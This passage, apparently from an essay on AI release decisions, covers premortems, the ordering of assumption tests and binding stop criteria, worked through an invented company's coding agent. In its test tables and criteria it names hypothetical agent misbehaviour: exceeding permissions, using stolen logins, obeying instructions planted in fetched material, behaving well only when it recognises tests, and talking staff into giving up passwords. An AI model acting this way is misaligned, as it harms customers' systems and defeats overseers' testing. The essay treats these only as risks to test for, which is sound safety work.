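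Students on a university course may have responded more actively. Dickinson describes a 2017 study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes. After a premortem, team members became better at seeing one another's point of view, and the teams took steps to improve their results. The students could act on what they had found because they would be working together for the rest of the semester.

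People who act on a risk usually change the plan rather than stop it. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who recommended the method but guessed that using it on a plan generally "won't cause it to be abandoned". He expected people to make small improvements instead. The management writers Koller and Lovallo go further, saying that a premortem takes place after the decision to proceed and is not designed to change it. They think this changes people's incentives, presumably because nobody has to fear that raising a risk will end the project.

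If they are right, the people most committed to a release might be less candid in a premortem that could stop it that day. An AI company can avoid this by using the premortem only to choose tests and stop criteria, and making the go/no-go decision after it has the test results.

Researchers would need plans with known results to test whether premortems improve such decisions. They could turn real projects into scenarios, as Gallop did with the torpedo, but include both successes and failures, and let teams choose to proceed, hold or stop. If teams that ran premortems stopped more of the failures than other teams did, but no more of the successes, the method would have improved their decisions.

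The best evidence on outcomes comes from a field experiment with about 50 army cadets. They worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a short premortem for half the exercises and their usual way of checking a plan for the rest. *Premortem light* reports that with the premortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, without taking longer overall. The cadets carried out their own plans, and researchers could count the mistakes. But they planned and finished each exercise in a single short session, while a company may need months to discover that a release has gone wrong.

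### Premortems by language models

More recent experiments have tried premortems on language models. Because a model can forecast hundreds of events for little money, researchers can measure accuracy as well as confidence. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to forecast 100 events, using a plain question and 37 other prompts, one of which was a premortem. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

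The premortem lowered the score by 0.008 compared with the plain question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second study with six models, a prompt that combined a premortem with scenario analysis made the forecasts slightly worse, though again not significantly. Forecasts made with the premortem averaged 15.4 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain question, so it did not make the models more hesitant. Current models are much more capable and may respond differently.

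Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, used premortems to make a model's answers safer. The model first lists ways its answer could cause harm, then works out the consequences and writes an answer that avoids them. On 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, three other language models rated the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5. For one small model, Qwen-3-8B, the average fell from 3.12 with no special instructions to 2.02 with the premortem. An ordinary safety instruction achieved about two thirds of that reduction, lowering the average to 2.39, so the premortem itself contributed less than the full drop. The method also improves one answer at a time, while a company deciding on a release needs to know what the model will do across millions of answers.

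A release team might instead ask a language model to suggest what the team's decision depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested how well models do this for their own forecasts. They had models forecast the same event many times and identified the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to name these questions in advance. For 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, they worded this request in eleven ways, one of them a premortem.

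The researchers combined the two lists, grouped questions that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained questions from both lists. For the Metaculus events, 40% of the groups did, compared with 71% if the questions had been shuffled randomly between the lists. For 59 basketball games, the figures were 13% and 39%. The models making the basketball lists had the same reports as the models making the forecasts, so missing information does not explain the poor match there.

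The models were mostly small, and the questions on which forecasts differ do not always determine the outcome. Still, a team that wants a model's help should get more than one list of what matters. It can have the model assess the release many times, compare the assessments, and investigate the facts on which they differ.

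## Testing the riskiest assumptions first

The invented company's premortem produced three assumptions to test, each tied to a failure that somebody had imagined. A release depends on many others, including some that nobody thinks to question. Planners can look for these in the plan itself, using two methods, one developed for the US Army and the other for new business ventures.

### Finding what the plan depends on

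The research organisation RAND developed assumption-based planning around the end of the Cold War, when the Army could no longer plan by extending current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, even if everyone regards it as a fact. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls important assumptions "load-bearing". The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In Dewar's example, a plan for a romantic dinner always depends on the guest being free, but that assumption is vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's birthday.

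Organisations rarely write down all their assumptions, so somebody has to infer them. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for choices in an organisation's plans. The Army's plan to stress offensive operations must have rested on some belief about the wars it would fight, but a promise to produce the best soldiers reveals no assumption, because any army would promise that. Similarly, a promise to put safety first depends on no particular assumption, but a release plan that lets an agent install software packages without asking depends on the packages being harmless or on the agent recognising the ones that aren't.

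RAND's team read the Army's draft doctrine, questioned the people who wrote it, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, 15 of which the documents stated. Among the examples the team published, only the unstated ones were arguably important, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would work well enough to matter. To find more unstated assumptions, Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, because an outsider will often add an obvious one.

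Planners then identify signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each vulnerable assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain when the dinner is on a patio. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, like repairing an unreliable car before the evening. A hedging action prepares for its failure, like arranging to borrow a neighbour's car. For the invented agent, a login attempt on an outside system would be a signpost, training the agent to ask before it exceeds its permissions would be a shaping action, and the central switch for network access is a hedging action.

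There is little evidence that assumption-based planning prevents failures. Dewar and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the value of a planning method in the short term, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. That test mostly measures the method's popularity. In one of Dewar's own examples, a manufacturer learned in late 2000 that its plans depended on the economic boom continuing, but the market fell before the company had fully considered what to do.

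*Discovery-Driven Planning* (McGrath and MacMillan, 1995) sets out a planning method for companies entering unfamiliar businesses. In such ventures, Disney had lost more than $1 billion on its European theme park and Federal Express had lost $600 million on a fax service. MacMillan told Knowledge at Wharton that a company launching something in uncertain times needs "to know from the start that the plan is wrong". Rita McGrath describes defining success three to five years ahead and working backwards to what must be true for it to happen. A summary on her website adds a checklist of these assumptions, with the "deal killers" and the ones that cost little to test near the top.

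If the invented company spreads its 1% limit on the risk of harm evenly over 20,000 customers, each customer can have at most about a one in two million chance of causing harm in the first year. The 300 employees who have used the agent for two months have together given it the equivalent of 50 years of use by one person. Even if nothing had gone wrong, that would be too little use to show that the risk is so small. The case for release must therefore rest on something else, such as the agent's habit of asking when a restriction blocks its work, which the company can test directly.

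### The monkey and the pedestal

Astro Teller, who runs X, a lab started inside Google to pursue ambitious projects, gives a simpler version of the same advice in *Tackle the Monkey First* (2016). He imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. The team should spend no time on the pedestal until it knows whether the monkey can learn. But people build the pedestal first because the boss will eventually ask for a progress report, and a finished pedestal looks better than a list of reasons why monkeys can't talk.

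Teller's real example is Foghorn, a project to turn seawater into fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward, so the team focused on whether the fuel could ever compete on price. The team decided to end its own project, which freed the money for other projects. An AI company has many pedestals to build, such as a payment system, a launch page and a smoother interface. These would be useful after a release, but they don't help the company learn whether the agent will break into somebody's server.

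### Which test comes first

Teller's advice doesn't settle whether a quick or inexpensive test of a fairly safe assumption should come before a slow or expensive test of a doubtful one. Suppose a company runs its tests one at a time and stops the project at the first failure. Each test takes an amount *c* of time or money and has a probability *q* of failing. The tests are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the others. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) describes the same problem for a machine that works only if every part works, so the tester can stop after finding one bad part.

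Take two neighbouring tests, 1 and 2, and let R be the probability that the company gets as far as this pair. If it starts with test 1, it pays for test 2 only when test 1 passes, so the expected cost of the pair is

R[*c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂].

If it starts with test 2, the expected cost is

R[*c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁].

Swapping the two makes no difference to any other test. The earlier ones are already over, and the company reaches the later ones only if tests 1 and 2 both pass, in whichever order it ran them. Both expressions contain R(*c*₁ + *c*₂), which cancels out. Starting with test 1 is therefore cheaper when *q*₁*c*₂ is greater than *q*₂*c*₁, or

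*c*₁/*q*₁ < *c*₂/*q*₂.

If a list of tests does not run from the lowest *c*/*q* to the highest, at least one neighbouring pair is out of order, and swapping it lowers the expected cost. Repeating this until no such pair remains puts the tests in increasing order of *c*/*q*, so that order has the lowest expected cost. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) gives the same order for a more general case, in which an item can fail a few tests and still be acceptable, provided every acceptable item goes through all the tests.

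A similar rule helps after an accident. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) considers a system that has failed because of exactly one faulty part. The cheapest search again starts with the part that has the lowest ratio of testing cost to probability of being the faulty one. As *Sequential testing problem* (2025) points out, the investigator can skip the final test, because if all the other parts work, the last one must be faulty. A company preparing a release can't skip that test, because there may be no fault or more than one.

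The invented company has three tests to put in order.

| Invented test | Weeks (*c*) | Chance of failing (*q*) | *c*/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions: does the agent stop and ask when it cannot finish a task within its permissions? | 4 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Hidden instructions: does it ignore orders planted in material it fetches? | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Real work: does it behave in tests as it does in real work? | 6 | 0.20 | 30 |

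If the agent fails here, the company holds the release and repairs the agent. The chance of failure is far higher than the estimated 0.5% chance of harm because an agent can fail a test without ever causing damage.

In the order shown, the company always spends four weeks on permissions. It goes on to hidden instructions with probability 0.60 and to real work with probability 0.60 × 0.95. The expected time is

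4 + 0.60 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.95 × 6 = 8.02 weeks.

Starting with the quickest test and then testing permissions takes 1 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.60 × 6 = 8.22 weeks on average. Reversing the best order takes 6 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.95 × 4 = 9.84 weeks. In the best order, the real-work test comes last because it takes six times as long as the hidden-instructions test but is only four times as likely to fail.

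Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but the best order can stay the same even if an estimate is fairly far off. If the chance of failing the permissions test were 0.20 instead of 0.40, its ratio would be 20, and it could still go first. The quickest-first order takes only one extra working day on average. In this example, a team that can't agree on the probabilities loses little time by starting with the short test, as long as it doesn't leave the permissions test until the end.

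### What a good order is worth

If the company is willing to run every test, the order affects how long testing takes but not the verdict. The agent passes all three tests with probability 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 45.6%, in any order. The best order saves 1.82 weeks over the reverse, which is worth about 0.036 if each week of delay loses 0.02. A perfect test for harm would be worth 0.495, so choosing good tests matters far more than ordering them well.

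A good order helps the decision mainly because managers learn of any bad news before the company has invested much. The permissions test ends in week 4 in the best order and in week 11 in the reverse one. By week 11, the company may have hired support staff, signed contracts and announced a date. Even if the managers ignore the money already spent, stopping then would mean breaking more promises than in week 4, which would hurt their reputation more.

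The order of the tests can change the verdict when time runs out. The three tests take 11 weeks one after another, but the planned release is eight weeks away. If the company used the best order and released the agent on schedule, it would have finished everything except the real-work test, which has a 20% chance of failing. In the reverse order, the unfinished test would be the one with a 40% chance of failing. Tests at the end of a schedule are the easiest to drop, which is a good reason not to put the most worrying one there.

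### Linked assumptions and parallel tests

The rule assumes that failures are independent, but in an AI system they often share a cause. An agent that respects its permissions may also be better at ignoring hidden instructions. Suppose that passing the permissions test cut the chance of failing the hidden-instructions test from 5% to 2%. The ratio for hidden instructions would rise from 20 to 50, above the 30 for real work, so the real-work test should come second. The team can update the probabilities after each result and reorder the remaining tests. This may not give the cheapest sequence, because a test may be worth running early for what the team would learn from it about the others.

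The real-work test is an example of this. If the agent recognises tests and behaves well only in them, it could pass the permissions and hidden-instructions tests too, and the company would learn almost nothing from either. The *c*/*q* rule includes the chance that a test stops the project, but not how much the other results depend on that test. This is a reason to start the real-work test earlier than its ratio alone would place it.

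The company could also run all three tests at once. It would have its answer after six weeks at most, and after five on average if it stopped at the first failure. This would take about 9.8 weeks of work on average instead of 8, plus enough staff to run three tests at the same time. But if the agent passes everything, testing in parallel meets the planned release date, while testing in sequence delays the release by three weeks and loses 0.06. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* covers batches of tests that cost less together than separately. Two tests of a coding agent might, for example, share a copy of a customer's network. Such savings would strengthen the case for running the tests at once.

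Running tests in sequence makes more sense when each one is expensive or when failing one would change the design of the rest. If the company had to retrain the agent after the permissions test, its results from a half-finished real-work test would be for the old version of the agent.

### What happened when start-ups tested their assumptions

The best evidence that testing assumptions changes decisions comes from randomised trials with start-ups. Business schools gave all the founders free training in the same tools, such as customer interviews, surveys and experiments. Only half learned to state a theory of why their business should work, derive hypotheses from it and use the tools to test them. One founder in this group, who sold electronics, believed customers cared about solving a problem and not about technical details. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for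 particular devices and others as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better.

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) reports the first trial, which followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. Founders trained to test hypotheses performed better and were more likely to change to a different idea, but they were no more likely to give up. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines this trial with three newer ones in Milan, Turin and London, 759 firms in total. In this larger sample, the training clearly raised the share of founders who ended their projects, by 9.8 percentage points, and they ended them about 2.7 weeks earlier. The estimated increase was between 9.6 and 15.8 points in the newer trials but only 3.5 points in the first, where it could easily have been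 due to chance.

The original finding about changing course did not hold in the same form across all four trials. The training had no clear effect on how often firms made major changes to their product or target customers. It made firms 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one such change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues think founders search in a more focused way when they have a theory. Trained firms also earned €6,999 more on average, but many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few successes could strongly influence that average.

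More closures are an improvement only if founders close the right projects. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, examined this for the 382 founders in two of the trials. During the trials, 45.3% of those trained to test hypotheses closed their projects, compared with 31.8% of the others. Two consultants, who didn't know which training each founder had received, scored the pitches founders had submitted beforehand. The projects that the hypothesis-testing group closed had scored no higher than the ones the other group closed, so the training did not seem to make founders abandon better ideas. Of the projects still running, 20.2% in the hypothesis-testing group had attracted outside funding, compared with 9.9% in the other group.

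About five years later, the difference in closures had reversed, and 75.8% of the hypothesis-testing group had closed their projects, compared with 81.8% of the others. More of the hypothesis-testing group had also launched ventures, 18.9% against 12.5%. The gap in closures is small enough to be chance, and the gap in launches is borderline significant. The researchers also relied on web searches for the 100 founders they couldn't interview. Still, the pattern suggests that many founders in the comparison group were going to close their projects anyway and took longer to find out.

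These trials come closer than any premortem experiment to showing that a method makes people stop when stopping is right. The founders were also deciding about their own projects rather than a plan a researcher had given them. But nobody taught them to test the riskiest assumption first, so the trials support testing assumptions in general, not testing them in *c*/*q* order. Founders can also learn from customers within weeks that an idea is weak, and they bear much of the loss if they continue. An AI company may see no sign of a rare harm for months, and much of the loss falls on other people.

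### Failing early in drug development

Drug companies have a strong reason to find failures early, because the large final trials (phase III) cost far more than the earlier laboratory work and small trials. In 2011, AstraZeneca began requiring teams to examine each drug's biological target, safety and commercial prospects, as well as whether it reached the right tissue and which patients it would suit. The company's scientists reported in 2018 that the success rate between choosing a candidate drug and completing phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

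That is a large improvement, but the new process may not have caused all of it. AstraZeneca had also withdrawn from several difficult fields, including depression and schizophrenia, and a company can raise its success rate by attempting easier drugs. Drugs usually take many years to go from selection to the end of phase III, so the company must have chosen many of the later successes before 2011. A success rate also doesn't count the good drugs that a stricter process abandons, and abandoning a good drug is the same kind of error as holding back a safe model.

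Eli Lilly instead had a small, separate unit called Chorus test quickly and cheaply whether a drug showed signs of working in patients, before the company paid for full development. Lilly's staff reported that Chorus took less time and money than the usual process. However, the company did not assign drugs to the two routes at random, and some of the saving may have come from postponing work that a successful drug needs anyway. Both companies' records fit the idea that early tests save money, but they are less convincing than the start-up trials.

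### The assumptions behind an AI release

Most releases of an advanced model depend on some version of the following assumptions. A team should still read its own plan for choices that reveal other assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail | An early test |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the most dangerous abilities | Testers gave it less time or poorer tools than a determined user would | Give a few experts the best tools available and several weeks |
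| It behaves in use as it does in tests | It recognises the tests | Compare its test results with logs from internal use |
| The safeguards hold | The company tried only obvious ways round them | Pay outsiders to defeat them before anyone polishes the product |
| Staff will notice harm | Nobody reads most of the logs | Stage a harmless break-in and time the response |
| The company can stop the model quickly | Cutting off access takes days | Rehearse a shutdown |
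| The weights stay secret | An employee or intruder copies them | Hire a team to try to steal them |
| Customers use the model under the conditions the company tested | They connect it to new tools or more sensitive systems | Watch what the first few customers connect |

Some of these tests take so little time that they should come before the long ones. If a shutdown rehearsal took the invented company one working day, or 0.2 weeks, and had even a 10% chance of failing, its *c*/*q* would be 2, compared with 10 for the permissions test. The company would first have to build its central switch, which it already plans to do. A staged break-in might take as little time, and it might also fail, since the person who reads the logs has admitted to checking only a sample.

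The assumption about customers is different because no test before release can settle it. A limited release provides some evidence, but the first customers may be more careful than later ones, and the agent may become more capable as it gets to know customers' systems. For an assumption like this, the company needs signposts that somebody watches after release and a hedge ready to use. If a customer connects the agent to a hospital's patient records, for example, the company's tests no longer cover what the agent is doing, and somebody has to decide that day whether it keeps its access.

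## Writing stop criteria that hold

A failed test stops a release only if somebody acts on the result, and the managers reading it may have reasons to explain it away. A stop criterion therefore has to specify in advance who will act on a failure and how.

### From "states and dates" to a full criterion

In *Quit* (2022), the former professional poker player Annie Duke calls such conditions "kill criteria". She advises anyone starting a project to imagine what they might learn that would make it not worth continuing, and to commit to quitting if they learn it. Otherwise people wait until they are certain the project has failed, which is too late. Stopping at the right time feels premature because the project still has some chance of success.

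The quotation site Quotewise gives her formula as "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." Someone in a junior job might decide to look for another if they haven't been promoted within two years. The state gives them something to check, and the date keeps them from giving the job more time indefinitely.

This is nearly enough for one person, who measures the result, makes the decision and acts on it. In a company, different people do these things. A tester and a release manager could agree on a state and a date, yet disagree about how to measure the state, who has to halt the release, and whether "quit" means a week's delay or the end of the project. A usable criterion for a company therefore has seven parts: a measurable state, a threshold, a method of measurement, a date, a consequence, a person who must act, and the terms for a waiver. (A waiver is a recorded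 decision to proceed although the project has met a stop criterion.)

Suppose the invented company's first draft reads "We will not release the agent if testing raises serious safety concerns." Everyone can agree to this, because nobody has to decide which concerns are serious until the results are in. The company replaces it with a full criterion that rules out general release on the planned day unless the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious unauthorised actions is below 1 in 1,000 realistic tasks. To allow for luck in the test, the company calculates this bound by a method that gives a figure at or above the true rate in at least 95% of such tests.

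| Part | The invented company's criterion |
|---|---|
| State | How often the agent takes a serious unauthorised action: using a login nobody gave it, getting round a network restriction, or changing data outside its task |
| Threshold | A 95% upper bound below 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| Method | 3,000 tasks based on employees' real work, on a copy of a customer's network. Two testers from outside the project classify every suspicious action |
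| Date | The planned release day, eight weeks after the premortem |
| Consequence | The release system stays locked while the company repairs the agent and repeats the test with new tasks |
| Person who must act | The head of security, who controls the lock and does not report to the release manager |
| Waiver | Only the board can grant one, in writing and before the release, stating the test result and its reasons |

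If the agent takes no serious unauthorised action in 3,000 tasks, the upper bound is just under 1 in 1,000. A single such action raises it to about 1.6 in 1,000, so the agent has to complete the whole test without one.

Because the criterion is worded as "no release unless", the release system also stays locked if nobody finishes the test. If the company had instead promised to release the agent unless the test went badly, it could run out of time and release the agent anyway, since there would be no bad result.

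The state has to be evidence about the risk. Hours of testing and the number of safeguards are easy to count, but they measure the company's effort. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Duke describes New York taxi drivers who stopped work once they had earned a set amount. They went home early on busy days and drove longer on slow ones, which cost them a lot of money. Their target was easy to measure, but it reflected what they had already earned rather than what they could expect to earn in the next hour.

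Passing the test does not show that the agent is safe enough to release. If 20,000 customers each gave the agent one task a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 serious unauthorised actions a day. Other safeguards would have to stop almost all of these from causing harm to keep the yearly risk below the company's 1% limit. The criterion can therefore block a release, but the rest of the evidence must also support releasing an agent that passes.

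Some events should halt the agent before the planned date. The premortem produced one candidate, a confirmed attempt by the agent to enter an outside system without permission, which the company makes a second criterion that applies at once. If it happens, the security engineer cuts off network access the same day, including for the 300 employees already using the agent.

### Do written rules make people stop?

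Duke writes that planning ahead in this way makes people more likely to cut their losses. The research partly supports her. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared techniques for getting people to stop putting money into losing projects. One of the three most effective was setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed. The other two were making a bad outcome less threatening and judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

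Pala, Vriens and Vennix report in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* that having people outline the advantages and disadvantages of each option in detail did not help. They also report that people who expected others to judge them on the success of their first investment became more committed to it. A company that writes good stop criteria but judges its release manager only on whether the product succeeds may therefore make those criteria less effective.

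*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports experiments in which senior executives tended to stay with a new product after its launch had failed. The researchers tested five remedies: stressing the uncertainty and possible bad outcomes, pointing out other uses for the money, having executives choose their own stopping rule at launch, having them commit to a rule somebody else had chosen, and giving the later decision to a new person.

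Better information and self-chosen rules did little. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by a rule chosen by somebody else, but no remedy removed the bias completely. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), a later paper with two of the same researchers, reports that between 45% and 100% of the executives carried on with the product, depending on the version of the experiment, whereas all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop. Some executives ignored a stopping rule they had written.

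### Beliefs that don't change

Biyalogorsky and colleagues also offer an explanation for why better information had so little effect. They gave 142 business students and middle managers a case about a company that makes emission valves for trucks. Some participants decided whether to launch a new valve and then took charge of it. Others only gave anonymous forecasts before moving to a different project. Everyone then learned that, after two years, the valve had won less of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The company would do better to withdraw the valve and sell the equipment, but of the 130 people who had favoured the launch or seemed likely to, 68 (52%) chose to continue with the valve.

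After the researchers controlled for people's current beliefs about the valve, having made the launch decision had no clear effect. Early optimism mattered more. People who started with a high opinion of the valve viewed the same disappointing market share more favourably. This fits the recent replication of Staw's experiment, in which responsibility for the first choice did not make people put more money into a failing division.

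People also tended to give more weight to whatever had gone well and less to whatever had gone badly. They did this even though an analyst had told them that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's financial success and market growth for 8%, and nothing they learned later changed those figures. An AI team could do the same after its agent fails a permissions test, starting to see the agent's excellent coding scores as more important and the failed test as artificial.

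A written criterion sets how much each result matters before anyone knows which results will be bad. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend basing stopping rules on objective data and giving the decision to someone with no earlier beliefs about the project. They did not test either remedy in this experiment, and they warn that neither is foolproof.

### The near miss

A rule can even make people more likely to carry on. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 business students a version of the valve case. Half of them read that the product's market share must be at least 25%. The share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two, so the product had failed by that rule. Yet 72.6% of the students who had the rule carried on with the product, compared with 50.8% of those who had no rule.

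Most of the difference came from students who had taken over the product. Among them, 68.8% of those with the rule carried on, compared with 35.5% of those without it. Among students who had launched the product themselves, the figures were 76.7% and 66.7%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So the rule largely cancelled the benefit of bringing in a new person, the remedy that had worked best for Boulding and colleagues. In a second experiment, the minimum was 10% and the product reached 9.5%. Among students who had taken it over, 56% of those with the rule carried on, compared with 25% of those without it.

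Liang argues that the minimum becomes a goal in itself, and an easier one than the company's real aim. People also try harder as they get close to a goal. The psychologist Clark Hull described this in the 1930s after watching rats run faster as they approached food. A market share of 23.75% is only 1.25 points short of the minimum, though it may look poor beside the original plan. Students who had the rule rated the product's performance as less bad and were more confident that it could still reach its objective.

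Another possible explanation is that students given the rule knew the company would accept 25%, while the others could only compare the result with a more ambitious plan. Those with the rule could fairly reasonably conclude that 23.75% was almost good enough. Liang also never tested a large miss. In both experiments the product ended up exactly 5% below the minimum (23.75 instead of 25, and 9.5 instead of 10). We therefore can't tell whether the rule encouraged people because the miss was small, or whether it would have done the same at a market share of 15%.

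Either explanation is a problem for a release team. Suppose the invented agent uses a stolen login once in 3,000 tasks. Managers with the criterion will see an upper bound of 1.6 per 1,000 tasks where they needed less than 1, and somebody will point out that 2,999 tasks went well. If they had no threshold and heard only that the agent had used a stolen login, they might be more alarmed.

### Why the studies disagree

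Boulding and colleagues found that a rule chosen by somebody else helped, but Liang found that such a rule made things worse. One difference is that the executives in Boulding's study committed themselves to the rule when they launched the product, while Liang's students only read about a minimum. In the first experiment, Liang did not specify what would happen if the product missed the minimum. In the second, Liang made clear that the project should then end, but nobody enforced this, and the rule still seemed to encourage people to continue. Stating a consequence may therefore not be enough if the people deciding are free to disregard it.

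The studies' findings also differ on who should choose the rule. *The effects of hurdle rates on the level of escalation of commitment* (2003) reports an experiment on hurdle rates, the minimum return a project must earn to continue. Managers who set their own rate were less likely to persist with a failing project, but a rate set by the organisation did not reduce persistence. *Hurdle Rate and Adverse Selection on Escalation of Commitment*, a study of 135 junior managers, also found that self-set rates worked better. Simonson and Staw likewise had people set their own targets.

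How strict a rule is and whether people accept it may matter more than who wrote it. In the 2003 experiment, managers who set their own rate chose a demanding one, above the average return on their investments. *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal on Software Project Escalation* (Lee, Keil and Kasi, 2012) reports an experiment with 349 information technology professionals. Very specific and very difficult limits on budget and schedule made them less likely to persist with a failing project, and their commitment to those limits also affected what they did.

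Simonson and Staw, Boulding, Biyalogorsky and Liang all used role-plays, in which the participants hadn't built the product and their careers didn't depend on it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon worked in a functioning organisation for *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*. They found some support, under certain conditions, for giving the later decision to somebody who hadn't made the first one. No one has compared stop criteria on real releases of AI models.

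### Rules about real money

Investors provide some evidence of what people do when their own money is at stake. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied about 190,000 customers of an online brokerage. For every investment, the brokerage made customers set a loss and a gain at which they would sell, but let them change both limits later.

Most customers planned to accept only a small loss while waiting for a larger gain. After losing money, however, they moved their loss limit further away, and after making money they tended to sell before reaching their gain limit. By the time they sold, most had a loss limit larger than their gain limit, the opposite of their original plan. Their rule specified a state and a threshold, and the price was unambiguous, but many still let their losses grow because they could change the rule after seeing the result.

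Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments in which people could accept or refuse a series of fair bets. Some had to set limits they couldn't change, and others set limits they were free to break. Most people in the second group broke their limits, but the group had been just as willing to start betting as the people with binding limits. The breakable limits seem to have given them false confidence.

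An AI company could make the same mistake. It might let staff use a riskier model because it has written stop criteria, then waive those criteria when the model meets them. If it would not have taken the risk without the criteria, having them has left it worse off.

Stop criteria seem to hold better when the consequence is automatic. In *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) tested this in a laboratory. The disposition effect is investors' habit of selling winning investments too soon and keeping losing ones too long. Investors who could have the computer sell automatically at a chosen price showed less of this habit. Merely reminding other investors of their plan when the price reached the limit had no significant effect. A warning light on a release dashboard is like the reminder, while a release system that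 locks automatically is closer to the automatic sale.

The comparison has limits, because an investor's computer can read the price, but people have to judge whether an AI agent's action was serious, and they can disagree. The invented company therefore has testers from outside the project make that judgment, and the lock depends on their answer.

### Choosing the threshold and the consequence

Someone with no stake in the launch should set the threshold, with the potential victims in mind. Much of the loss from a break-in would fall outside the company, so even a perfectly rational team building the agent would choose too loose a threshold if it considered only the company's interests.

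Leaving the team out altogether would also be a mistake, given the evidence for self-set rules. The team knows what the agent does and where a test could mislead, so it can propose what to measure and how. It can also make the threshold stricter. People who helped write a criterion may also find it harder to dismiss as an outsider's invention.

When a stop criterion is met, a temporary hold is usually a better response than cancellation. A four-week hold would lose the invented company 0.08, while releasing an agent with a 2% risk of harm has an expected loss of 1. Because the loss from a hold is comparatively small and the company can lift it later, the hold can begin without a meeting. The managers then meet to decide whether to lift it, so the people who want to release the agent have to make the case, whereas if a bad result only led to a meeting about whether to stop, that burden would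 fall on the people who want to stop.

Liang advises organisations to guard against the near-miss effect by turning people's attention back to the final aim. People at the invented company's meeting can begin by asking whether the risk of harm is below 1%, and describe what the agent did before anyone mentions the distance from the threshold. The company can also write into the criterion that a narrow miss has the same consequence as a wide one.

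The launch date can distract people from the aim. In the McKinsey interview, Duke describes a runner in the 2019 London Marathon who broke her leg at mile eight and ran on to the finish. Duke suggests attaching an "unless" to every goal. The invented company can do this by saying wherever it gives the date, even in messages to customers, that the agent will launch that day unless it fails the test. A manager who holds the release after a failed test is then doing what the company said it would do.

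### Rules written too early

People who write a criterion early know less than they will later, as when AI developers set capability thresholds for models they haven't built yet. Pala and colleagues object that fixing a stopping condition beforehand makes it harder to diagnose problems as the project develops. Thinking about causes can also help people pull back. In their experiment, students who had backed a supermarket's discount strategy learned that it was doing badly. Those who saw a diagram of how the important factors affected one another went on to invest an average of about €433,000, compared with €624,000 for those with no aid.

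The objection is strongest when the criterion measures the wrong thing. During a trial run, the invented company might discover that its definition of a serious mistake includes a harmless one, such as the agent retrying an expired password on a server it has permission to use. Keeping that definition would hold back a safe agent. The company might also find that the test misses something dangerous, such as the agent persuading an employee to give it a password.

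Before seeing any test results, a company can decide how much harm it would accept, because that depends on what the victims would lose and what customers would gain. Later it learns mostly about how to measure the risk, so it has more reason to revise the method than the threshold. The team can diagnose the causes of a problem during a hold, when a wrong answer is less dangerous than after a release.

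The company can revise a criterion as long as it does so on the record and before anyone sees the results. The record should include the old and new wording, the date, the reason and the approver's name. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main measure in advance, and an independent committee can check that the change came before the results. Duke points out that people can also set kill criteria after a project has begun, so a team that discovers a new danger halfway through can add one.

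In the invented example, the company could correct the rule about expired passwords after a trial run on practice tasks, as long as it has not started the 3,000 tasks that count. If someone proposes the same correction after the agent has failed because of an expired password, it may still be right, but by then everyone knows which wording would let the release go ahead. The company therefore has to treat the proposal as a request for a waiver and send it to the board.

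## Looking at the evidence more than once: stopping rules in clinical trials

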